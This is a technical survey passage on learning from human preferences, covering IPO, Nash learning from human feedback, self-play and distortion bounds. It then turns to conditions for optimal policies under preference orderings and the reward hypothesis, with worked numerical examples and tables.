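Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replace the reward with a function of the preference probability. Their general objective, ΨPO, is

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π generates y, a fixed opponent μ generates y′, and Ψ turns the probability that y beats y′ into a score. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the score is the difference in reward, and maximising the objective gives the same policy as RLHF. With the log-odds, small improvements to a near-certain win add a lot to the score. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 73% adds 1.

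Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, so Ψ(p) = p. The loss for a preference pair is

( log [π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − log [π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

Suppose a share p of annotators choose the first of two responses. DPO's loss is lowest when the first response's log-ratio exceeds the second's by ln(p/(1 − p))/β, and IPO's is lowest when the difference is (p − ½)/β. The table gives both differences for β = 0.1.

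| Share choosing the first response | DPO's best lead | IPO's best lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

The last row matters most because datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy then loses its effect. IPO stops at 5, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are 148 times those under the reference policy.

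Because of this limit, even a perfect IPO fit leaves the rejected response more likely than the chosen one if the reference policy made it more than 148 times as likely, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO, like DPO, also doesn't keep each response's probability near its reference value.

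IPO does not solve the problem of cycles, because it still gives each response one score, its win rate against a fixed opponent. Suppose the opponent gives response A 80% of the time and responses B and C 10% of the time each. C wins 64% of comparisons with this opponent and B wins 36%, so IPO favours C, even though B beats C 70% of the time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let the opponent adapt, but they still have to fit a model of pairwise preferences first. A designer can start with a language model prompted to compare responses, then train it on human judgements. Errors in this preference model can produce a bad policy, as errors in a reward model can. But given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on which pairs annotators saw most often, unlike the fitted reward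 in the 70% cycle.

The second stage looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where the probability is the average over prompts and over responses from both policies. One player's gain is the other's loss, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution. Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, and the solution wins at least half the time against every opponent. Munos and colleagues also charge each player β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique.

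Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by averaging their log-probabilities, with a small weight on the reference policy.
2. Estimate how often each response beats the responses of this mixture.
3. Multiply each response's probability under the mixture by exp(η × win rate), where η is the step size, and rescale.

Suppose the mixture gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and η = 1. C has the highest win rate, so its probability rises to 0.115, while B's falls to 0.087. Once C becomes common, B will win more often and its probability will rise. Without the pull towards the reference policy, the probabilities can keep cycling, and only their average over time converges. Deploying that average would mean storing many versions of a language model.

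Nash-MD's final policy converges to the equilibrium, so the designer needs to keep only that policy. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, lowering this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a separately adjustable probability for every response. For language models, Munos and colleagues run an approximate version that samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture, then uses the preference model's prediction as a reward.

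They tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. In the table, a weight of 0 means the policy plays against itself, and a weight of 1 means it always plays against the fine-tuned reference model.

| Weight on the reference model | Wins against the reference model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
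| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Playing against a mixture worked better than either extreme. But the policy trained only to beat the reference model was the worst at beating it, so the choice of goal can't explain all the differences. Munos and colleagues say the results don't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and they did not tune the settings thoroughly.

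### Self-play without a second player

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one policy can play both sides of the game. If two copies of a learning algorithm start from the same policy, the symmetry of the game makes their updates identical, so a single copy playing against itself reaches the same policies. With a suitable algorithm, the average of these policies approaches a Nash policy. After T updates, the error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, or to 1/T if one policy clearly beats all others.

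In control tasks, self-play preference optimisation compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The trajectory's reward is based on its share of wins, divided equally among its steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards. Unlike a fitted reward, this reward changes with the policy, so a trajectory that once won most comparisons would receive less as the trajectories in the queue improve. IPO also becomes a form of self-play if the current policy generates both responses in each pair and annotators label each new pair, as Munos and colleagues note.

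Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a reward model that they updated throughout training. On cyclic preferences over three options, self-play found nearly exact Nash policies, while the reward model usually led to a policy that always chose one option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane divided into eight slices, and each slice lost to the next one around the circle. The robot swept out full circles during training, so its average behaviour was right, but at any moment its policy favoured particular places, and another policy could beat it.

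Self-play also did better on a task that required a high total reward but a low reward in the last quarter of each run. A reward for individual states and actions can't express that requirement. When true rewards determined the preferences, self-play matched or beat the reward model. It did noticeably worse on some tasks when the researchers randomly reversed some labels, because it had no model to average out the errors. A program answered every comparison in these experiments, and people could not easily supply that much feedback.

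### Distortion: the cost of disagreement

A policy that is hard to beat can still give people less utility than they could have had. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. All users share the same κ, which sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices.

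*Distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, for the worst possible population. The permitted policies are those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible. The table gives approximate bounds for large κ.

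| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between κ and a multiple of κ² | At least exponential in κ |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least κ/2 | At least κ/2 |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)). If users choose the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons, κ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

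Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference affects choices only a little more than a fairly strong one. Suppose κ = 4.6, 18% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other 82% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. B wins 50.4% of comparisons, so Nash learning and RLHF both choose it if nothing limits the policy, even though B's average utility is 0.08 and A's is 0.18.

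The proof for Nash learning is short. Write U(π) for a policy's average utility. Straight lines above and below the logistic curve show that, for any two policies,

P(π preferred to π′) − ½ ≤ κ · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)], where ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ

Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. π wins at least half of its comparisons with π′, so the left side is at least 0. Therefore U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the bound above. The proof does not depend on how often annotators saw each pair.

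RLHF does depend on that frequency when users disagree. Suppose there are three responses with these utilities, again with κ = 4.6:

| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

People choose A over B 69% of the time. They choose A over C only 4.4% of the time, and B over C slightly more often, 4.9%, because of the small group that loves B. If annotators almost always compare A or B with C, and rarely with each other, the fitted reward ranks B above A. If everyone had the same utilities, one reward could fit all three pairs, and it would still rank A above B even if the two were rarely compared.

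Suppose the reference policy splits its answers almost evenly between A and B and almost never gives C. The KL limit may then let training move nearly all the probability to A or to B, but not to C. RLHF moves it to B, with an average utility of 0.04, and Nash learning moves it to A, with an average utility of 0.19. As κ grows, an exponentially smaller group is enough to rank B above A, and B's average utility shrinks with the size of that group, which produces the exponential bound. Without the KL limit, both methods would choose C, and the mistaken order of A and B would not matter.

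Gölz and colleagues simplify the problem in several ways:

- They consider one prompt at a time, so nothing depends on generalising between prompts.
- The policy can be any distribution within the KL limit.
- Users' utilities share a common scale, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same κ.
- The main bounds assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, although the paper also gives bounds for finite data.

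The exponential result also requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy generated the data, the known lower bound on RLHF's distortion is only about κ, and the true distortion is unknown. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility RLHF loses with typical users. Average utility can also be high even when one group of users gets none.

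### Close votes and strong preferences

Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies suit a divided population better than reward maximisation does. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of responses. The first prefers B to A, the second A to C and the third C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while RLHF without a KL penalty gives only A. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the Nash probabilities become 32%, 32% and 36%, but RLHF switches entirely to B.

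This advantage depends on the cycle. If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives the first. If that share falls to 49%, it always gives the second. A reward maximiser does the same, so Nash learning gives a large minority no extra protection.

A policy that wins more comparisons can also have a lower average reward, even when a single reward explains every preference. In another example by Munos and colleagues, three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, but the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time has an average reward of 0.73. Always giving the third response yields only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two policies. Which policy serves people better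 depends on whether the large reward for the second response reflects a real benefit, which can't be determined from the win rate.

### Predictable answers

Pásztor and colleagues object that a Nash policy usually has to randomise when no response beats all the others. A user who asks the same question twice may then get different answers, which is a problem where consistency matters. They propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which one player, the *leader*, writes a response first. The other player, the *follower*, sees it and tries to write one that people prefer. The leader learns to choose the response that is hardest to improve on. Without penalties, the leader never needs to randomise, because the follower sees the actual response even if the leader picked it at random.

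Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. The leader chooses B, which loses 60% of comparisons to its strongest rival, while A would lose 70% and C 80%. The Nash policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%, and loses at most half of its comparisons on average, whichever response it faces. The leader's predictable answer therefore has a guaranteed win rate 10 percentage points lower than the Nash policy's. But the follower can help adjust the answer to the individual user. Starting from B, it suggests A, then C, so the user sees all three responses after two revisions.

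In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the leader did about as well as a policy trained with Nash learning, and the follower beat both Nash learning and RLHF. The follower had an advantage because it receives a finished answer before writing its own. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with.

### Convergence and uncertain preferences

The KL penalty that helps Nash-MD converge also changes the policy it converges to. In the earlier 70% cycle, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the penalised equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 58%, 8% and 34%. A policy that always answered C would win 60% of comparisons against this equilibrium, which is unbeatable only when the KL penalties are subtracted from the win rates.

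*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the Nash policy of the original, unregularized game. The algorithm uses the results of the previous round to predict the opponent's next move, which damps the policy's circling around the equilibrium. After an initial period, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, and the final policy converges without averaging across rounds.

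The theorem requires a Nash policy that gives every response a positive probability. A single nonsensical response that loses to all the others breaks this condition, and a language model can write an enormous number of such responses. The bound on the initial period also grows with the square of the number of responses divided by the sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 1,000 responses, that factor alone is at least 10²⁴. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead addresses instability by placing self-play inside a series of more stable problems. It proves that the final policy converges even when the policy has limited parameters.

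All these methods treat the estimated preference probabilities as correct, though a 51% majority may just be noise. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent choose both a policy and the preference probabilities, which must stay within a set distance of the estimates. Suppose the true share of people who prefer A to B could be anywhere from 46% to 56%. Without a KL penalty, ordinary Nash learning uses the estimate of 51% and always answers A, so it might win as few as 46% of comparisons. The robust policy answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, which guarantees that it wins at least 47.6%.

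The guarantee fails if the true preferences lie outside the set. Computing the exact solution is intractable in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate game. In small numerical games, their policy had a better worst-case result than Nash-MD on every prompt. In a summarisation test, outside language-model judges preferred its summaries in five of six configurations.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that a worst-case opponent is the right standard at all. They replace the game with a chain of revisions. From a response y, the next response y′ has a probability proportional to

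π_ref(y′|x) · exp(U(y, y′))

where U(y, y′) is higher when people are more likely to prefer y′ to y. In the 70% cycle, with log-odds for U and an even reference policy, a chain at A moves to C with probability 62%, stays at A with probability 27% and moves to B with probability 11%. Repeating the step leads to a stable distribution, here one third for each response, and the distance to it shrinks by at least 18% per step.

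According to their analysis, if U is exactly a difference in rewards, the chain reaches the RLHF policy in one step, and Nash learning with the same U has the same solution. If preferences are only slightly cyclic, the first step of either method almost matches RLHF, and the second makes most of the correction for cycles. A developer whose annotators' preferences are rarely cyclic would therefore gain little from either method over RLHF, and could get most of that gain in two steps.

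## Optimal behaviour for goals that no reward function can express

Some preferences contain no cycles but still can't be expressed by a reward function. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may want it to be as safe as possible, and care about speed only when two plans are equally safe. This goal ranks all plans consistently, but no reward function reproduces the ranking. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) work out when an agent can still behave optimally for such a goal.

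### A goal as an ordering

Their model, the *Direct Preference Process*, is a reinforcement learning problem with an ordering in place of the reward. The agent alternates between observing and acting, and stops after T steps. For a chatbot, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are its replies. A *history* is everything that has happened so far, and a *trajectory* is a complete history. The next observation may depend on the whole history, so the model covers a user who remembers what the chatbot wrote earlier.

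Because chance affects what happens, a policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories. The goal is an ordering of these distributions. A ⪯ B means that B is at least as good as A, A ≺ B that B is strictly better, and A ∼ B that they are equally good. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as good as any other policy's.

Let αA + (1 − α)C be the gamble that gives A with probability α and C otherwise. Four properties of the ordering matter:

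- *Total preorder.* For any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A (or both). If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C, which excludes the cycles of the previous section.
- *Consistency.* If A ⪯ B, then αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C for every C and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same C into both options never reverses a preference, though it may turn a strict preference into a tie.
- *Convexity.* A ⪯ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C, again for every such C and α. Strict preferences now have to stay strict. Economists call this condition independence.
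- *Interpolation.* If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then αA + (1 − α)C ∼ B for some α from 0 to 1. Economists call this continuity.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that these properties determine whether a reward exists. An ordering is a total preorder with convexity and interpolation if and only if there is a reward function r, which may depend on the whole history, such that

A ⪯ B exactly when E_A[Σ r(h_t)] ≤ E_B[Σ r(h_t)]

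where h_t is the history after t steps. The total reward of each trajectory is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The worst trajectory gets 0 and the best gets 1. The others get numbers from their break-even points. If the owner finds a one-hour delivery exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best trajectory and a 30% chance of the worst, the one-hour delivery gets 0.7. Interpolation ensures that this break-even point exists, and convexity ensures that averages of the numbers rank gambles correctly. The agent can receive a trajectory's whole number as reward at the last step.

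### A complete ranking with no optimal policy

A total preorder compares every pair of distributions, but it doesn't guarantee a best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. A light starts green. At each step the agent presses a button or leaves it alone, and the light then turns green or red with equal probability. A distribution's score is the expected number of presses if the agent is certain to leave the button alone first and then see green. Otherwise, the score is minus that number.

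At the start, no policy can guarantee that the light turns green, so pressing lowers the agent's score. The best plan is never to press, which scores 0, while a plan to press only after leaving the button alone and seeing green scores −0.5. Once the agent has left the button alone and seen green, those events are certain. Pressing then scores 1 and leaving the button alone scores 0, so no policy is best both at the start and at this later point.

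The ordering violates consistency. After the green light, pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 0, so pressing is preferred. But if each option is mixed equally with a trajectory in which the light turned red and the agent never pressed, pressing scores −0.5 and not pressing scores 0, so the preference reverses.

The worst-case rule for choosing among several possible rewards has the same defect. In the earlier delivery example, route A earned 10 if the owner cared about speed and 0 if the owner cared about quiet, route B earned the reverse, and route C earned 6 either way. Suppose a coin toss will either force the robot to take route B or let it choose between A and C. Before the toss, planning to take A guarantees an average of 5 under either reward, while planning to take C guarantees only 3. If the toss leaves the choice open, A guarantees 0 and C guarantees 6. The robot's best plan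 therefore switches from A to C, although the robot has learned nothing about what the owner wants.

### Working backwards

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the ordering of distributions over attainable trajectories is a consistent total preorder, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. The ordering does not need to satisfy convexity or interpolation.

The proof builds the policy backwards from the end. At every history with one step left, the policy takes the action that leads to the best distribution. A best action exists because there are finitely many actions and the ordering compares them all. The proof then moves back one step, keeps the later choices fixed, and chooses the best action again, repeating this until it reaches the start.

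The proof that the constructed policy is optimal assumes, by induction, that no rival policy does better from any later history. At the current history, a rival leads to a mixture of distributions, one for each action it might take and each observation that might follow. We can replace these one at a time with the distributions that the constructed policy reaches from the same points. Each replacement is at least as good as the original, so by consistency the mixture never gets worse, and by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the first. Replacing the rival's current action with the best one then gives what the constructed policy achieves, so the rival was no better.

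In the button problem, this argument fails at the replacement step, because pressing after the green light improves that branch but makes the mixture worse.

When a reward exists, the same backward procedure gives the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a history is its reward plus the expected value of what follows under the best action. Planning backwards therefore depends on consistency, and numerical rewards are a special case. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives a related equation for agents that combine rewards by rules other than addition. It likewise uses a preorder to compare the results.

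### A strict tie-breaking rule

The robot owner's goal uses two scores: u₁, the probability that nobody gets hurt, and u₂, the expected speed. B is better than A if u₁(B) > u₁(A), or if u₁(B) = u₁(A) and u₂(B) > u₂(A).

| Plan | Safety, u₁ | Speed, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | 1 | 2 |
| Reckless | 0.9 | 9 |

The ranking is Reckless ≺ Slow ≺ Fast. Interpolation would require a gamble between Reckless and Fast that is exactly as good as Slow. Any chance of Reckless, however small, lowers safety below 1 and makes the gamble worse than Slow. With no chance of Reckless, the gamble is just Fast, which is better than Slow. No such gamble exists, so no reward function expresses the goal. The ordering is still convex, because mixing the same plan into two options shrinks the gaps in both scores but never reverses them. The owner therefore still has an optimal policy.

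The reward 100u₁ + u₂ ranks the three plans correctly at 105, 102 and 99, but it would give a plan with safety 0.99 and speed 9 a score of 108, wrongly ranking it above Fast. A larger weight on safety corrects this case, but a smaller gap in safety then causes the same error.

In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an ordering with every property except interpolation can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single reward. Two outcomes are compared by the first number on which their lists differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of events and shows that two numbers are enough if one outcome is infinitely bad and preferences among the safe outcomes are ordinary. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward for a safer option, but takes the higher reward when both options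 are equally dangerous.

### An unacceptable risk

The other example by Colaço Carr and colleagues treats any chance of some event E, such as an injury, as unacceptable. Let P_A(E) be the probability of E under A, let u be an ordinary score for each trajectory, and let c be a positive number such that u is always above −c. The score of a distribution A is

- the expected value of u, if P_A(E) = 0;
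- −c · exp(P_A(E)), if P_A(E) > 0.

(The published formula writes the constant as β without stating its sign. It has to be negative, as −c is here, because otherwise greater risks would get higher scores.)

Suppose that c = 10, a safe on-time delivery scores 5, and a safe late one scores 2. A 1% chance of injury gives a score of −10.10 whether or not the parcel would otherwise arrive on time, and a 2% chance gives −10.20. On-time delivery is preferred to late delivery when both are safe, but the two tie when each carries a 1% risk of injury. Mixing in the risk removes the strict preference without reversing it, so the ordering is consistent but not convex. Interpolation also fails, because any chance of injury is worse than a safe late delivery.

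The table compares these goals with the ones that lack an optimal policy. All of them are total preorders.

| Goal | Consistency | Convexity | Interpolation | Reward exists | Optimal policy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tie-breaking rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unacceptable risk | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Worst case over several rewards | No | No | Yes | No | No |
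| Button problem | No | No | No | No | No |

Few people would want a robot to follow either of the middle goals literally. A real vehicle can never reduce the chance of injury to zero, so under the unacceptable-risk rule it would minimise that chance and ignore whether parcels arrive on time. Under the tie-breaking rule, speed would matter only when choosing between plans with exactly equal risks. Under either rule, the vehicle would accept any delay to lower the risk by one in a trillion. The examples prove that optimal policies do not require rewards, but not that people's goals look like this.

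### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the long-debated *reward hypothesis* of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal and which inputs the reward function can take.

If a goal is just one desired policy that never randomises, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a suitable reward, which is +1 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. The tie-breaking and unacceptable-risk goals both have such a policy, so a reward that can depend on the history could produce the right behaviour for either. But the designer would have to know the optimal policy before writing the reward. This reward also penalises a harmless detour as much as hitting a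 pedestrian.

In complex environments, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so how the reward ranks the other policies affects what the agent learns to do. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones.

Most reinforcement learning also uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that Markov rewards can express every reasonable preference. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the missing condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1. Suppose two histories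 are worth 10 and 4, and the extra step has a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.5. The longer histories are worth 1 + 0.5 · 10 = 6 and 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 3, so the gap halves from 6 to 3.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the ordering meets this condition and the other four requirements (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). They also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. They describe an algorithm that constructs the reward from an ordering already known to meet these conditions. It sorts the possible steps by preference, finds the break-even probabilities by repeated halving, and uses them to calculate the rewards and discount factors.

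### Goals that need memory

Some goals fail only this last condition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study an agent that has two actions and should choose a different one in each of two states. For example, a robot might move back and forth between two rooms and have to switch on the lamp in exactly one of them. If both ways of doing this are optimal under a Markov reward, then switching the lamp on and leaving it off are both optimal in each room, so switching on both lamps or neither is also optimal.

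Goals that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small random environments. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. A linear program can efficiently find a suitable reward for a given environment or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

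Bowling and colleagues reply that the two-room goal violates temporal γ-indifference, and that a richer description of the state solves the problem. If the state records what the robot did in the previous room, the reward can favour doing the opposite.

Ordinary caution about gambles also requires memory. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total has this preference, because √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. Earning 3 more raises the square root by 1 if the agent has earned 1 so far, but by only 0.46 if it has earned 9. A Markov reward cannot value the same event differently depending on past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible trajectories identically must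 give totals that differ only in their zero point and unit. A reward that can depend on the history can express the agent's preference, because maximising an expected value satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards does. This excludes the tie-breaking rule and the worst-case rule, except in degenerate cases. It also excludes maximising one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits violate independence. For example, if the goal is to maximise speed while keeping average noise at or below 5, a plan with speed 3 and noise 5 is better than one with speed 10 and noise 8, which breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed equally with staying at home, which has speed 0 and noise 0, both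 mixtures respect the limit. The mixture containing the faster plan is then better, because its average speed is 5 and the other's is 1.5. This fully reverses the original preference, so consistency fails too, and the guarantee of Colaço Carr and colleagues does not apply.

The examples of Colaço Carr and colleagues challenge the reward hypothesis more seriously than the two-room task does, because no reward function can express them, however much memory is added. A defender of the hypothesis can still reject preferences that violate a condition as irrational. For interpolation, this argument is reasonable, since most people accept a tiny risk of death to cross the road for something they want.

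Some instructions are about what the agent *could* do. For example, whether an agent obeys "Always be able to return to the start" depends on which routes exist, even if it never uses them. Skalse and Abate show that for each environment, some reward function expresses such a task, but usually no single reward function does so in every environment. An ordering over trajectories has the same limitation, because it ranks only what actually happens.

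### From an ordering to a working method

The Direct Preference Process assumes a finite number of steps, observations and actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues defend the finite horizon by arguing that human labellers can rank only finite trajectories. For tasks without a fixed end, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if the first policy's histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that this lets the preference switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

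The assumption that people can compare everything is harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally happy with an apple or a banana from having no preference at all, which some philosophers believe can happen with justice and mercy. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who encodes a goal as a reward has to rule out such incomparable values. The Direct Preference Process drops the reward but keeps this restriction, so it cannot represent the answers of raters in Christiano and colleagues' study who said they could not compare two clips.

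The optimal policy may also need more memory than the agent has. An agent that sees only a summary of the history can be optimal only if, whenever attainable histories of the same length share a summary, some single action is optimal after all of them. A chatbot that has lost an early message about a nut allergy cannot be optimal if no reply is best both with and without the allergy. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a summary is adequate if the ordering depends only on how often each combination of summary and action occurs, and the summary contains everything needed to predict the next observation and the next summary. They call the second condition a strong assumption.

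Working backwards through every history is rarely feasible. With ten possible messages on each side and ten exchanges, there are 10²¹ trajectories. Skalse and Abate point to practical algorithms for tie-breaking rules, constraints and risk aversion, but a designer has to supply the objectives. Skalse and Abate add that most methods for learning from people fit a Markov reward, so they will be misspecified if people have goals of these kinds.

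Colaço Carr and colleagues offer no procedure for learning the ordering from data, and ordinary preference pairs contain too little information to identify it. Suppose a rater ranks an on-time delivery above a late one and both above an injury. These rankings are consistent with the unacceptable-risk rule, but also with a reward function that assigns the three outcomes 5, 2 and −10. To distinguish the two, we need the rater to compare gambles, such as a certain late delivery against an on-time one with a 1% chance of injury. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.99 · 5 − 0.01 · 10 = 4.85, which is higher than the late delivery's 2, but the rule ranks the late delivery first.

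Even a rater's choices between gambles can't prove that the rater follows a strict tie-breaking rule. If the rater refuses the 1% risk, a reward of −1,000 for an injury explains the refusal. For any finite set of strict preferences that the rule produces, a reward with a large enough weight on safety fits them all. The data can't show whether the rater would accept a risk smaller than any in the questions, so the designer has to assume an answer.
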